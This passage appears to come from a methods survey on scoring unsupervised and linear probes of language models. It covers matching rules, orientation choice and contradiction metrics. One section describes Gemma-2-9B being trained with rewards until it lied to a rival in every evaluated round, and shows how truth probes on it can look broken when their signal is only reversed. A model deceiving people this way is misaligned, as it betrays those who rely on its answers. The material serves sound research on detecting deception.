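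Researchers in this field also disagree about whether to match once or several times. *PACO* (2026) calls a single matching for all the images "Strict-Hungarian" and separate matchings for known and new categories "Greedy-Hungarian". Suppose cats are a known category and foxes are a new one, and a model puts all the cats and an equal number of foxes into the same group. With separate matchings, the group is labeled "cat" when scoring the known categories and "fox" when scoring the new ones, so both scores are perfect. Only half of the images count as correct under a single matching. *PACO* uses the single matching as its main measure because it is stricter.

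### Scores far below chance

A truth probe can score near zero for reasons other than the language model having hidden or lost the truth, as experiments in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) show. The paper also cites two studies that report AUCs of about 0.37 after certain kinds of training or prompting, but its experiments don't establish that such reasons explain those results.

In the experiments, a language model plays a game in which the prompt contains a secret bit. The model should report the true bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. It answers with a letter, and the code that links letters to bits changes every round, so a probe can't succeed by always associating one letter with one bit. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival in every evaluated round.

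Jayabahu then trained a probe to predict the bit from the model's activations, using only conversations with allies. In these, the true bit always matches the answer the game requires, so the labels cannot determine which of the two the probe has learned. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. In conversations with rivals the two are opposites, so the probe's AUCs for the truth and for the required answer must add up to 1. At the model's final layer, the AUC for the truth averaged 0.006 over three training runs, so the AUC for the required answer averaged 0.994.

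A probe whose scores were unrelated to the bit would have an AUC near 0.5. An AUC of 0.006 means that in 99.4% of pairs made up of one round with a bit of 1 and one with a bit of 0, the probe gives the higher score to the round with a bit of 0. With about 150 test rounds, an AUC this far from 0.5 would almost never occur by chance. The activations must therefore still contain information about the bit, and the probe's score has the opposite meaning when the model talks to a rival. Best-of-two scoring on those rounds would have reported 0.994 and hidden the reversal.

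Probes trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, with the true bit as the label, had an AUC of 1.000 in all three runs. They had about twice as many training examples as the other probes, and they had labeled conversations with rivals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating truth from the required answer. The result does show that a linear probe can recover the bit, but the prompt states the bit, so the probe may only be reading a copy of it. Jayabahu also tested a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Probes could recover the bit in that version too, but only from later layers, and none of the models tested on it lied reliably.

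Testing the probe on more conversations with allies would not have revealed the ambiguity. For Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a probe trained under one system prompt with a probe trained under another. When tested under the second prompt, both were right on every held-out conversation with an ally, but their AUCs on the same conversations with rivals were 0.986 and 0.080. Best-of-two scoring would turn the 0.080 into 0.920 and make the two probes look nearly interchangeable.

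### Measures of contradiction

Some reversals show up as contradictions between a probe's own answers, so a researcher can detect them without labels. Sadiekh and colleagues compare a probe's outputs on a safe statement and a harmful one that contradicts it, each followed by "Yes" or "No". Let $p^+$ and $p^-$ be the outputs for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and let $\bar p^+$ and $\bar p^-$ be those for the harmful one. Their *contradiction index* is

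$$\text{CI}=p^+\bar p^+ + p^-\bar p^-,$$

which is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Their *polar consistency* is

$$\text{PC}=\tfrac12\big[(p^+-\bar p^-)^2+(p^--\bar p^+)^2\big]\cdot\operatorname{sign}(p^+-\bar p^+)\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\bar p^--p^-).$$

Accepting the safe statement should coincide with rejecting the harmful one, so the squared differences should be close to zero. The product of signs is negative if the probe scores one statement higher when the answer is "Yes" and the other higher when it is "No". The first and third rows of the table are examples from Sadiekh and colleagues.

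| Probe | $p^+$, $p^-$ | $\bar p^+$, $\bar p^-$ | PC | CI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts the safe statement | 0.92, 0.08 | 0.11, 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| The same probe, reversed | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.89, 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts both statements | 0.74, 0.26 | 0.84, 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Accepts both, with each pair adding up to 1 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.74 |

Sadiekh and colleagues call the third case "inverted" because the probe contradicts itself. The second row shows that neither measure detects a complete reversal. Sadiekh and colleagues list accuracies of at least 0.75 both for probes that favor harmful statements and for probes that favor safe ones, which makes sense only if they score accuracy under the better orientation.

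The contradiction index is a more reliable warning than PC. If a probe's outputs for "Yes" and "No" add up to 1 for each statement, the two differences whose signs appear in the formula for PC are equal, so PC can't be negative even when the probe contradicts itself. This is a serious limitation because CCS trains probes to make those outputs add up to 1. The contradiction index can still detect a partial reversal, such as a probe that is right on affirmative sentences and wrong on their negations.

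PC and CI both respond to the meaning of "not". When Sadiekh and colleagues replaced the word with the meaningless string "ttt", PC changed by an average of 0.274 and CI by 0.322 in the larger models. When they compared negated statements with rephrased ones, PC differed by only 0.030 and CI by 0.073.

### What to report

A published score for an unsupervised method should come with the rule used to choose the orientation, including whether the orientation was chosen once or several times and whether test labels were used. It should also come with the score for an orientation fixed before the test and the score of a baseline put through the same procedure. Vicidomini's paper is a good model because it states that training labels were used to set a single sign, and that labels were otherwise used only to choose the layer and compute the score. It also notes that writing the pairs of true and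 false sentences already required knowing the facts.

A few labeled items from outside the test set are usually enough to choose the orientation beforehand. If only the test set is labeled, a researcher can split that set in half, use each half to choose the sign for the other, and average the two scores. Independent random guesses then score 50% on average, however small the test set is.
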